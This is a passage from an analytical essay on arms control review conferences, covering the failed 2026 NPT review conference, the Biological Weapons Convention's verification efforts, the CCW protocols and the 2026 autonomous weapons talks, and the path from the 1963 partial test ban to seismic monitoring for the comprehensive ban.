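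The 28 actions with the best rating were not all complete, because that rating meant only that states were making progress. The plan was also hard to score, because many actions only asked states to "encourage" or "facilitate" something. The non-proliferation actions did better partly because they mostly asked states to carry on as before. Reaching Critical Will campaigns for disarmament, so it may have marked the nuclear powers severely. But *Implementation of the 2010 NPT Action Plan* (Mukhatzhanova, 2013) also found very limited progress on disarmament after three years.

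Some of the progress owed little to the action plan. The main cuts in deployed weapons during those years came from New START, which the American and Russian presidents had signed a month before the 2010 conference opened. The five nuclear powers met several times afterwards, but Gandenberger and colleagues found that they concentrated on a glossary of nuclear terms, which was not part of the action plan.

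The Middle East conference did not take place in 2012, and in 2013 Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in protest. At the 2015 review conference, Arab states insisted that the Middle East conference be held by March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada refused, according to Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015), and the review conference ended without a final document. It failed partly over a promise that had helped to make the treaty permanent in 1995.

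### The 2026 conference

The eleventh conference ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. New START had expired in February. American and Israeli forces had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and had begun a second round of attacks in February 2026. A fragile ceasefire was in place between the United States and Iran.

The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated his own draft in the first days instead of waiting for the committees. He then revised it four times, so some accounts count four drafts and others five. According to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the draft shrank from thirteen pages to eight. The draft that failed in 2022 had 289 paragraphs.

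In the last week of the conference, Viet asked delegations to comment on the text in order, starting with the preamble. After two full sessions they had still not finished the preamble, according to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026). Elbahtimy, who followed the conference in New York, concludes that going through a text in order works badly when each government cares about a few issues. A government has little reason to give way on one paragraph before it knows what it will get in another.

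Most of the revisions weakened the text. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, traced how a reference to the consequences of "any use" of nuclear weapons became one to the consequences of "nuclear war", which seemed to leave room for smaller uses. Their account and that of Flatoff and Kimball also show who wanted what:

| Subject | Fate of the text | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
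| Disarmament negotiations | Calls for negotiations, or even urgent talks, gave way to "constructive dialogue" | The five nuclear powers |
| North Korea's nuclear programme | Dropped | Russia, with support from Iran |
| Safety principles for Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant | Dropped | Russia |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | Dropped | Russia |
| Support for the test ban | Kept | A large majority, against the United States |
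| Iran's compliance | Left in brackets, the sign of an unresolved passage | The United States for, Iran against |

The proposal on human control at first had unusually broad support. Cambodia, for example, argued that no state should let an automated system decide to use nuclear weapons. But Russia called the reference to human control unnecessary.

The bracketed paragraph called for a prompt return to compliance with inspection agreements and ended with the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on faulting Iran. Iran refused to be named and also objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities.

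### Who blocked what

No state formally vetoed the document. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the president, Viet, could either put the draft forward on the last afternoon, which would have forced an objector to speak up in public, or withdraw it. He withdrew it and later said he wanted to stay neutral. By then he had little chance of forcing a vote, because the final draft had appeared around midnight, as the last day began, and the rules required a 48-hour delay before a vote.

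The American representative said that the United States had been ready to accept the final draft, which still contained the sentence on Iran, and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, puts more of the blame on the American demand for that sentence and the refusal to criticise the attacks. Neither account is complete, because the deadlock required both governments to hold firm. Elbahtimy adds that the weakened draft had left even many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to its adoption.

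The United States then proposed to save seven paragraphs on improving the review process by adopting them as a separate decision. The paragraphs would have required the nuclear powers to discuss their national reports with the other parties in person. Viet had already limited this requirement to the next review cycle and moved the discussion into a "private plenary".

According to the summary in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), Russia rejected the proposal, China objected to adopting one part of a package, and Japan supported it. Viet concluded that there was no consensus. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names Iran as a third objector and describes the request as Viet's own. The evidence of objections is therefore good for Russia and China but thinner for Iran.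 Arms Control Today's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* had already reported an impasse over the idea at a preparatory meeting in 2025.

The conference adopted a procedural report and set the next meeting for 2031. The Netherlands had suggested 2030, with one fewer preparatory session, but the president found no consensus for that, according to UN Transcripts' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026).

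Earlier failures were easier to attribute. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded that the conference president held Russia alone responsible in 2022. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the failures of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each to deadlock over a single regional issue, and advises the parties not to make such issues the focus of a review. That would remove some occasions for a veto, but it would be hard to do when the dispute is about an attack on nuclear facilities or a party's failure to comply, since a review is supposed to consider such matters.

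### Shared norms or political weather

Defenders believe the conferences have built common standards and helped keep 191 states in the treaty. (Some sources count 190, because the parties never settled North Korea's status.) No state has left since North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 (Wan, 2026, *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*). NTI credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of thirty or forty nuclear-armed states.

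The membership figures are better evidence of the treaty's value than of its conferences' value. South Africa, China and France all joined within two years of the failed conference of 1990, and no member has left after any of the three latest failures. Most members have reasons to stay that don't depend on the conferences, including security and access to nuclear technology.

The conferences' effect on language is easier to see. In 2010 the parties expressed deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted conferences on the subject, and by late 2014, as Gandenberger and colleagues report, 155 governments had joined a statement on it. This campaign led to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The nuclear powers tried to remove phrases from the 2026 draft, which suggests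 that they expected others to quote those phrases back to them.

Sceptics reply that a conference mostly reflects the state of relations between governments. MP-IDSA roughly agrees, linking comprehensive outcomes to favourable political conditions. Christopher Ford, who later criticised New START's commission, wrote in the Hudson Institute's *The 2010 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2010) that reaching an agreement is not a success in itself. The scores for the 2010 plan support Ford's point, at least on disarmament.

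But relations between the great powers don't predict the outcomes very well. The 1985 conference reached consensus when nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and four years after Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq. Chatham House attributes this to a decision by Washington and Moscow to set their differences aside and protect the treaty. The 1990 conference failed as the Cold War was ending, because the parties could not agree on a test ban. Tension makes failure more likely, but a government's willingness to let a conference fail over its own demand seems to matter more.

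The events of 1995 do not fit either camp's explanation well. The largest gains came that year, the only one in which the nuclear powers needed something from everyone else. If shared norms were the main force, those gains should have come gradually as the norms took hold. The promises of 2000 and 2010, when the treaty's future did not depend on the result, had much less effect.

The sceptics can explain that bargain but have more trouble explaining its result. The decision on extension bound every party, and the habit of consensus did not prevent it. Delegations knew that if they failed to agree, the conference would have to vote and the supporters of permanence would probably win, so a state that held out risked getting nothing in return. A veto does the most damage when the parties can accept the result of using it. In 2026, failure left every legal obligation unchanged, so the United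 States and Iran could both refuse to move with little immediate consequence.

The harm may come later. Viet called a third failure disastrous for the treaty, and Wan fears that the treaty will gradually become irrelevant without any state leaving it. Elbahtimy rejects the argument that the treaty can function normally without agreed outcomes, on the grounds that its authority depends on states continuing to invest in it.

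The non-nuclear states could use their leverage over extension only once. They can still threaten to leave, but for most of them that would mean giving up protection they want against their neighbours' ambitions. Many have long insisted that making the treaty permanent did not entitle the five nuclear powers to keep their weapons permanently. Viet included this principle in his first draft in 2026, then removed or weakened it in the revisions, along with much of the other strong language on disarmament.

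## Review conferences on biological and conventional weapons

The NPT required inspections, so its review conferences had findings to discuss. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and no organisation to run it. A party that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the states most likely to be suspected held vetoes. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, also had no means of checking compliance. The parties to both treaties tried to fill these gaps at review conferences.

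### Declarations about laboratories

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States raised the outbreak around the time of the Biological Weapons Convention's first review conference, in March 1980. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

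At the second review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, in 1986, the parties agreed to exchange information every year on their high-containment laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they widened these declarations to cover defensive research programmes, past weapons programmes, vaccine plants and national laws. The conferences described the declarations as a political commitment, but the treaty does not require them and nobody checks what states declare.

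Participation has been poor. Roughly four in ten parties filed a declaration in the early 2010s, and the share passed half only in the early 2020s. Filing a declaration is also weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987 while running a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The declarations give governments something to ask questions about, but they do not count as deepening the agreement.

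### The failed verification protocol

The 1991 conference also asked government experts to study whether verification was technically possible. In 1992 and 1993 they examined 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, inspections and the sampling of equipment. Violations can be hard to detect because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax. A state can also produce a dangerous quantity quickly from a small culture, so there may be no stockpile to find. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could provide useful information.

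A special conference in 1994 then created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The group began work in January 1995. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare relevant sites, accept some randomly chosen visits and admit investigators if another party alleged a breach.

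On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that redrafting would not make it acceptable. The United States argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets. The experts' findings gave some support to the first claim. The second was also self-interested. In September, American officials told reporters that the need to keep certain biodefence projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Other governments, including Iran and China, had their own complaints, so the text might have failed even with American support.

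The protocol would have been a separate agreement for each state to ratify, so the other parties could have finished it without the United States, but they chose not to. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, and visits only to other countries would have provided little reassurance while imposing costs on its competitors.

On the last day of the 2001 review conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference's president suspended the meeting for a year to prevent its collapse. When it resumed, the parties could agree only on annual meetings about subjects such as national laws and disease surveillance. The Ad Hoc Group formally still has a mandate but has not met since 2001.

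Later conferences made small additions. In 2006 the parties created an Implementation Support Unit, with three staff, to collect the declarations and help governments carry out the convention. In 2022 they set up a working group on subjects including compliance and verification, which they had avoided negotiating for two decades. They hoped it would finish before the end of 2025. In December 2024 it failed to agree even on two less disputed proposals, for a scientific advisory body and for help with peaceful uses of biology. The group can work until the tenth review conference, due no later than 2027, but it can only make recommendations, and only by consensus.

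### A framework with separate protocols

The CCW, by contrast, has almost no limits on weapons in its main text and puts them in protocols, each covering one type of weapon. To join the convention, a state must accept at least two protocols. The parties can adopt a further protocol at any conference they call for the purpose. It takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only the states that accept it. According to the Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the convention has 128 parties, but only 111 had joined its protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026.

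A government that dislikes a new protocol can decline to join it. Because the parties adopt protocols by consensus, it can also prevent the other parties from adopting it.

The convention began with three protocols, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby traps, and on incendiary weapons. It had no regular reviews. The first review conference, held in sessions in 1995 and 1996, recommended considering a review conference every five years, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

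That first conference was also the most productive. In October 1995 it adopted a ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Several countries had developed such weapons, but no army depended on them. The Pentagon had renounced them only weeks before the conference opened, after years of resisting a ban, which suggests that the approaching date had some influence on its decision. The protocol took effect in 1998 and created a new obligation, so it counts as deepening, though it required armies to give up little. It did not ban lasers that armies depended on, such as those for measuring range and guiding bombs, even if they might blind someone by accident.

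In May 1996 the same conference rewrote the protocol on mines. The revised protocol required anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. Mines laid outside marked and guarded areas had to destroy themselves within thirty days, with a backup that would disable nearly all the rest within 120 days. States could postpone some of these requirements for nine years. The revision also added an annual conference supported by the United Nations, a group of experts and national reports.

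The fifth protocol, from 2003, deals with shells and bombs that fail to explode. After the fighting ends, whoever controls the territory must clear them, and the side that fired them must help where feasible. The protocol does not restrict any weapon and applies only to conflicts after a state has joined. No CCW negotiation since then has produced a new protocol. At the 2006 review conference, the Austrian delegate Wolfgang Petritsch regretted that five years of intensive work on anti-vehicle mines had ended without a protocol, according to the United Nations record.

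### Why the mine and cluster bomb campaigns left

In the 1990s mines were killing or injuring an estimated 26,000 people a year, most of them civilians. Campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, but the 1996 protocol still allowed armies to use them. That October Canada invited sympathetic governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban.

The governments that accepted Canada's invitation negotiated the mine ban treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. The CCW decides by consensus, so the same objection there would have blocked the treaty. Instead, 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December, and it took effect fifteen months later. Its members have since destroyed more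 than 55 million stockpiled mines.

The campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and often leave some unexploded, followed the same route. At the 2006 review conference, several states asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement on these weapons. When others refused, Norway started separate talks. In May 2008, states meeting in Dublin adopted the resulting treaty, which bans nearly all cluster munitions.

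The major military powers then returned to the CCW to seek a weaker rule. The draft protocol considered at the 2011 review conference would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep many newer ones, some of them only for a transition period of up to twelve years. The United States was its main supporter. About fifty states, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, rejected it because they thought it would make the remaining weapons acceptable again.

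By using the veto in 2011, the supporters of strict rules protected the standard they had set in 2008, but the largest holders of cluster munitions remained under no specific limit. Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. It is hard to know whether the 2011 draft would have changed this, since many of the munitions were made after the draft's 1980 cutoff.

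### Autonomous weapons at the Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's current test concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without a human operator's intervention. The fifth review conference set up an expert group on them in December 2016 (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (mandate reprinted in United Nations, 2025).

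The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. As 日本時事新聞 summarises it, states should keep these weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration of use, and be able to switch them off where feasible, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross was less satisfied, pointing out that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the law of war and that the text no longer included a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, despite wide support for one.

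Governments arrived at the review conference in Geneva on 16 November with incompatible plans. In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding text would be easier to update and would not have to wait for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians. Austria, Mexico, Brazil and four other states wanted a protocol within a year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador, proposed a compromise of two years of talks.

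| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision of the conference | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day in a dispute over the rights of observers. Observer organisations, including the European Union, had long been allowed to speak. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and it did not formally review how the convention was working. According to Reaching Critical Will, the parties' whole annual meeting the year before had lasted 31 minutes.

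By the middle of the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted a large majority for binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to the disarmament writer Magnus Løvold (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026), the proposed "protocol" then became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements as its supporters tried to win over Washington and Moscow. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still gave the experts a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate", "prohibitions" and "restrictions". By 3.30 the draft had replaced the first with "elaborate" and dropped the other two.

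Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected, but the conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed to AFP that some countries had refused the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). The public votes also fit Løvold's account. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

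Under the decision of 21 November, the expert group will draft an instrument by consensus and recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The ministry is partly right, because the experts may now write an instrument instead of a list of elements, and they have two years instead of three. But after ten years of formal work no state has accepted a new obligation, and any one of the 128 parties can still block a protocol in 2028.

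### Strict rules and wide membership

The protocols and the separate treaties suggest what each route costs:

| Agreement | How states adopted it | Approximate membership | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Consensus in the CCW | 111 | All three joined |
| Revised mines protocol, 1996 | Consensus in the CCW | Just over 100 | All three joined |
| Anti-personnel mine ban, 1997 | Separate talks, voting allowed | 160 | None joined |
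| Explosive remnants, 2003 | Consensus in the CCW | 100 | All three joined |
| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | Separate talks, voting allowed | 110 | None joined |

The states with the largest arsenals did not join the separate treaties, although they had joined the CCW's protocols, which required less. Even without them, the mine ban has more members than the CCW itself.

Separate protocols made it easier to add obligations, because a state could accept the convention without accepting every future rule, and nobody had to reopen the old text. Regular conferences gave campaigners a date to work towards. But these features produced new rules only when the major powers allowed them. A government that could simply refuse to join a protocol may still block it, because it expects to be judged by the new rule anyway. The mine ban probably had some influence of this kind on American policy, though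 the United States had already stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992.

Moving negotiations to another forum works best when a rule is useful even without the countries that refuse to join. A country that clears its minefields protects its farmers whether or not Russia does the same. The biological verification protocol offered much less without the United States, which helps explain why the other countries didn't try to finish it on their own. Even the mine ban began to lose members once they felt threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving it, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty.

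Campaigners now want to take autonomous weapons out of the CCW too. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for this within hours of the decision. A separate treaty could probably attract many of the states that voted for negotiations in October. But 日本時事新聞 points out that a treaty without Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan but not those neighbours. A ban on weapons that target people might still appeal to governments with no plans to build them, but governments that expect to face such weapons in a war will find it harder to join without their rivals.

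## From the 1963 partial test ban to the 1996 comprehensive ban

Nuclear testing is a good case for studying how a narrow treaty grows, because the parties stated their final goal at the start. In the preamble to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain said they sought to end all test explosions of nuclear weapons "for all time" and would keep negotiating. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Governments did not finish negotiating a ban on all tests until 1996, and it is still not in force.

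### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study how to monitor a test ban. They agreed that instruments could easily detect explosions in the air or the sea. But a deep underground test sends only seismic waves to distant instruments, and these can resemble the waves from a small earthquake. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land. These would have correctly identified about 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT). Inspectors would have had to check the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

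American weapons scientists led by Edward Teller then published ways to hide a test. The best known was decoupling, which means exploding the device inside a large underground chamber to muffle the seismic signal. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, argues that the scientists designed these studies to undermine President Eisenhower's test ban talks. Johnson once coordinated Greenpeace's campaign against testing and is not a neutral witness, but decoupling is a real problem whatever the scientists' motives were. In 1960 Eisenhower offered a partial ban instead.

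The two sides also disagreed about inspections. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over them, while the United States wanted them to be automatic, according to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that he might accept two or three a year, according to a history published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Khrushchev thought the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already offered two to four, but Dean denied it. The United States came down to seven, and the Soviet Union would not go above three. They never agreed on how large an area inspectors could search, so it is hard to know how far apart they were.

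A partial ban avoided the problem, because each side could monitor it with its own instruments. It also had more support in Washington, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a full ban. In May 1963, 34 senators proposed a partial ban, and on 2 July Khrushchev said he would sign one. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a result after the Cuban missile crisis, and their governments signed the treaty three weeks after talks opened in Moscow.

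By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, even though nobody had built the network that the experts discussed in 1958. Doubts about verification therefore better explain why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests than why it took three more decades to agree to ban them.

### Stepping stone or safety valve

Defenders of the partial ban, which more than a hundred states joined, see it as a step toward later agreements. The Nuclear Museum cites the State Department's view that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development but set an important precedent for later arms control. It also quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

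Critics argue that the 1963 treaty relieved public pressure over nuclear testing without ending the tests. The protests of the 1950s had focused on fallout, especially after doctors found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. As Johnson argues, the treaty ended most of the fallout and so removed the visible reminder of the arms race, while weapons scientists went on testing underground.

The usual tallies, which vary slightly between sources, give these totals:

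| Years | U.S. tests | Soviet tests | Both, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1958 | 188 | 82 | 34 |
| 1959–1960 (moratorium) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1963 | 153 | 138 | 97 |
| 1964–1973 | 389 | 174 | 56 |
| 1974–1983 | 184 | 236 | 42 |
| 1984–1992 | 110 | 84 | 22 |

The United States and the Soviet Union tested more often after the 1963 treaty than they had before their earlier testing moratorium, and about two thirds of all their tests came after 1963. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1987) likewise found that the treaty moved the signatories' testing underground without significantly reducing the number of tests. Testing did fall sharply from 1962, when the four nuclear powers of the time carried out a record 178 tests, but that year was exceptional because Washington and Moscow had just abandoned the moratorium and were hurrying to catch up.

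The counts show that the partial ban did little to restrain weapons development, but not that public anger would have produced a full ban without it. The Joint Chiefs accepted even the partial treaty only on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous underground testing programme, and the dispute over inspections was unresolved. If the Moscow talks had failed, further testing in the open air would have been more likely than a full ban. France continued such tests until 1974 and China until 1980.

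The safety-valve argument is stronger for later years. Western peace movements shifted their attention to the Vietnam War, and when they returned to nuclear weapons in the early 1980s, they campaigned mainly against new missiles. Johnson, who is sympathetic to them, concedes that they paid little attention to testing.

### The limits of 1974 and 1976

In July 1974, at a summit in Moscow, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but only starting in March 1976. John Edmonds, later Britain's chief test ban negotiator, said it "imposed no serious limitation" on the superpowers' weapons development. The Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal called it a "disgraceful conspiracy" that stifled efforts to reach a full ban. Ringdal found that the treaty reduced the size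 of the tests but not their number.

The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 closed a loophole through which either country could have presented a weapons test as an engineering project. Both had experimented with nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. The treaty applied the 150-kiloton limit to any single peaceful explosion. A group of explosions could exceed that limit, up to a total of 1,500 kilotons, if the other side could send observers. The treaty also provided for a Joint Consultative Commission, with functions much like those of the Standing Consultative Commission.

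This commission had almost nothing to do. Neither treaty took effect until December 1990, and by then both countries had ended their programmes of peaceful nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union had never carried out a peaceful explosion large enough to trigger an inspection. The negotiations were more useful than the commission. Roland Timerbaev, a senior Soviet negotiator quoted by Johnson, thought they tested his government's willingness to accept intrusive verification and may have helped prepare for later arrangements.

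### The talks of 1977 to 1980

President Carter thought the 150-kiloton threshold was too high to be worth defending in the Senate and tried for a full ban instead. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiations in October 1977. At first they disagreed about how intrusive verification should be, whether to allow peaceful explosions, and whether France and China had to join before the treaty took effect. In the first year, the Soviet Union offered a moratorium on peaceful explosions and moved closer to the Western position on verification, while the United States softened its demands on inspections.

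As a treaty became more likely, the American laboratories and the Joint Chiefs resisted harder. They argued that small Soviet tests might go undetected, and that the United States needed occasional tests to be sure its own weapons were safe and reliable. Better seismometers could resolve only the first objection. Carter tried to satisfy opponents by shortening the proposed ban to five years and then to three, and by permitting very small explosions. The House Armed Services Committee described this as "the worst of both the political and military worlds".

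In 1979 Margaret Thatcher, who planned to modernise Britain's nuclear forces, became prime minister, and the hostage crisis in Iran began to take up Carter's attention. The talks stopped after Ronald Reagan won the November 1980 election, and his administration formally withdrew in 1982.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit. Arguments about Soviet cheating kept the 1974 treaty stuck in the Senate, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recalls. The dispute was partly about geology. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the magnitude of its waves, using a formula that has to fit the rock at the test site. Two widely used formulas, with *Y* as the yield in kilotons, are approximately

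magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y* in Nevada,

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y* at the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan.

An explosion of 150 kilotons registers a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada but 6.1 in Kazakhstan, where the harder, cooler rock carries seismic waves better. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Kazakh explosion would estimate its yield at more than 400 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had cheated.

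In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared a moratorium on testing, which lasted nineteen months although no other nuclear power joined it. During it, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic stations near the main test sites in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Over fourteen months the scientists recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes and a small earthquake. They found that nearby stations could detect even a decoupled test of one kiloton. According to Johnson, this helped Gorbachev extend the moratorium but had little immediate effect in Washington.

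The governments then ran their own experiment. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and in September Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. Besides seismometers, they used a cable lowered into a hole near the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the wave's speed indicated the size of the explosion. These independent measurements also helped seismologists correct their formulas.

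In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed new verification protocols to the 1974 and 1976 treaties. For a planned weapons test above 50 kilotons, each side could measure the explosion on the other's territory with cables or at three designated seismic stations. Above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors. The US Senate approved both treaties unanimously, and they took effect on 11 December. The protocols gave the United States more access than it had sought in 1963, but the Soviet Union had already conducted its last test on 24 October, seven weeks before the treaties took effect.

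### The Group of Scientific Experts

Another group of seismologists had been working on a full ban since 1976, with much less publicity. After an expert meeting in Geneva in 1973, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research institute, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, which later became the Conference on Disarmament, created the Group of Scientific Experts.

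The group's task was to design a worldwide system of stations, data links and data centres for detecting and identifying seismic events. The conference did not ask it whether governments should ban testing, which helped because a government could send seismologists without committing itself to a ban.

Experts from 21 member states of the conference attended at least one of the first four sessions, along with invited experts from Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand and Norway. The Americans came to the first session, in August 1976. The British and Soviet experts missed it but had joined by the following summer. India and Pakistan also took part, and by 1986 a Chinese expert was attending. Membership and leadership were fairly stable. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden was chairman until his death in 1982, and Dahlman succeeded him. Frode Ringdal of Norway was scientific secretary for all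 twenty years.

The group first had to decide what data countries would share. Under its plan, each station would routinely report basic measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. For events of interest, a country could request the full recording, which contained far more data. In the 1970s national centres could exchange only the basic measurements, because they sent data by telex over the world weather network.

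The group's three large tests followed the improvement in communications:

| Test | What countries shared | How they processed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly basic measurements, over weather service lines | Experimental international data centres |
| 1991 | Basic measurements and full recordings, by high-speed links | Four centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Continuous data from a planned network of 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations | One prototype centre, in Arlington |

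The participants mostly used natural earthquakes, which supplied plenty of events without the need for nuclear explosions. More than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff to the third test, and the Arlington centre's reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events. The centre also began receiving data from instruments that detect underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles.

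The group kept meeting after the three-power talks collapsed, and its members recorded unanimous agreement in its third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984). Reagan's government opposed a full ban but supported seismic research, which also helped it monitor Soviet tests. Reagan sent a congratulatory message when Norway opened a new array of seismometers in 1985 (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*). Afterwards, 84 participants from 41 countries attended a workshop there for the whole Geneva conference. National institutes such as NORSAR did most of the work and supplied the money and staff, while the Geneva meetings connected that work to governments.

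When treaty negotiations finally began in 1994, the diplomats had a tested design for a seismic network. The comprehensive ban provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, close to the network used in the third test, and its negotiators modelled the other three monitoring networks on the seismic one. Ringdal (1996) credited the group's work for much of seismic monitoring's lead over the other methods at the time. After the treaty was signed, the Arlington centre transferred its software in stages to the permanent data centre in Vienna, finishing in 2002, and several of the group's experts went to work on the system there.

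The diplomatic deadlock ended and negotiations began for political reasons, not because of the group, which had by then met for almost eighteen years. But without the group, negotiators would probably have needed several more years to design and test a network, and the opportunity might have passed.

### Moratoria and the final negotiation

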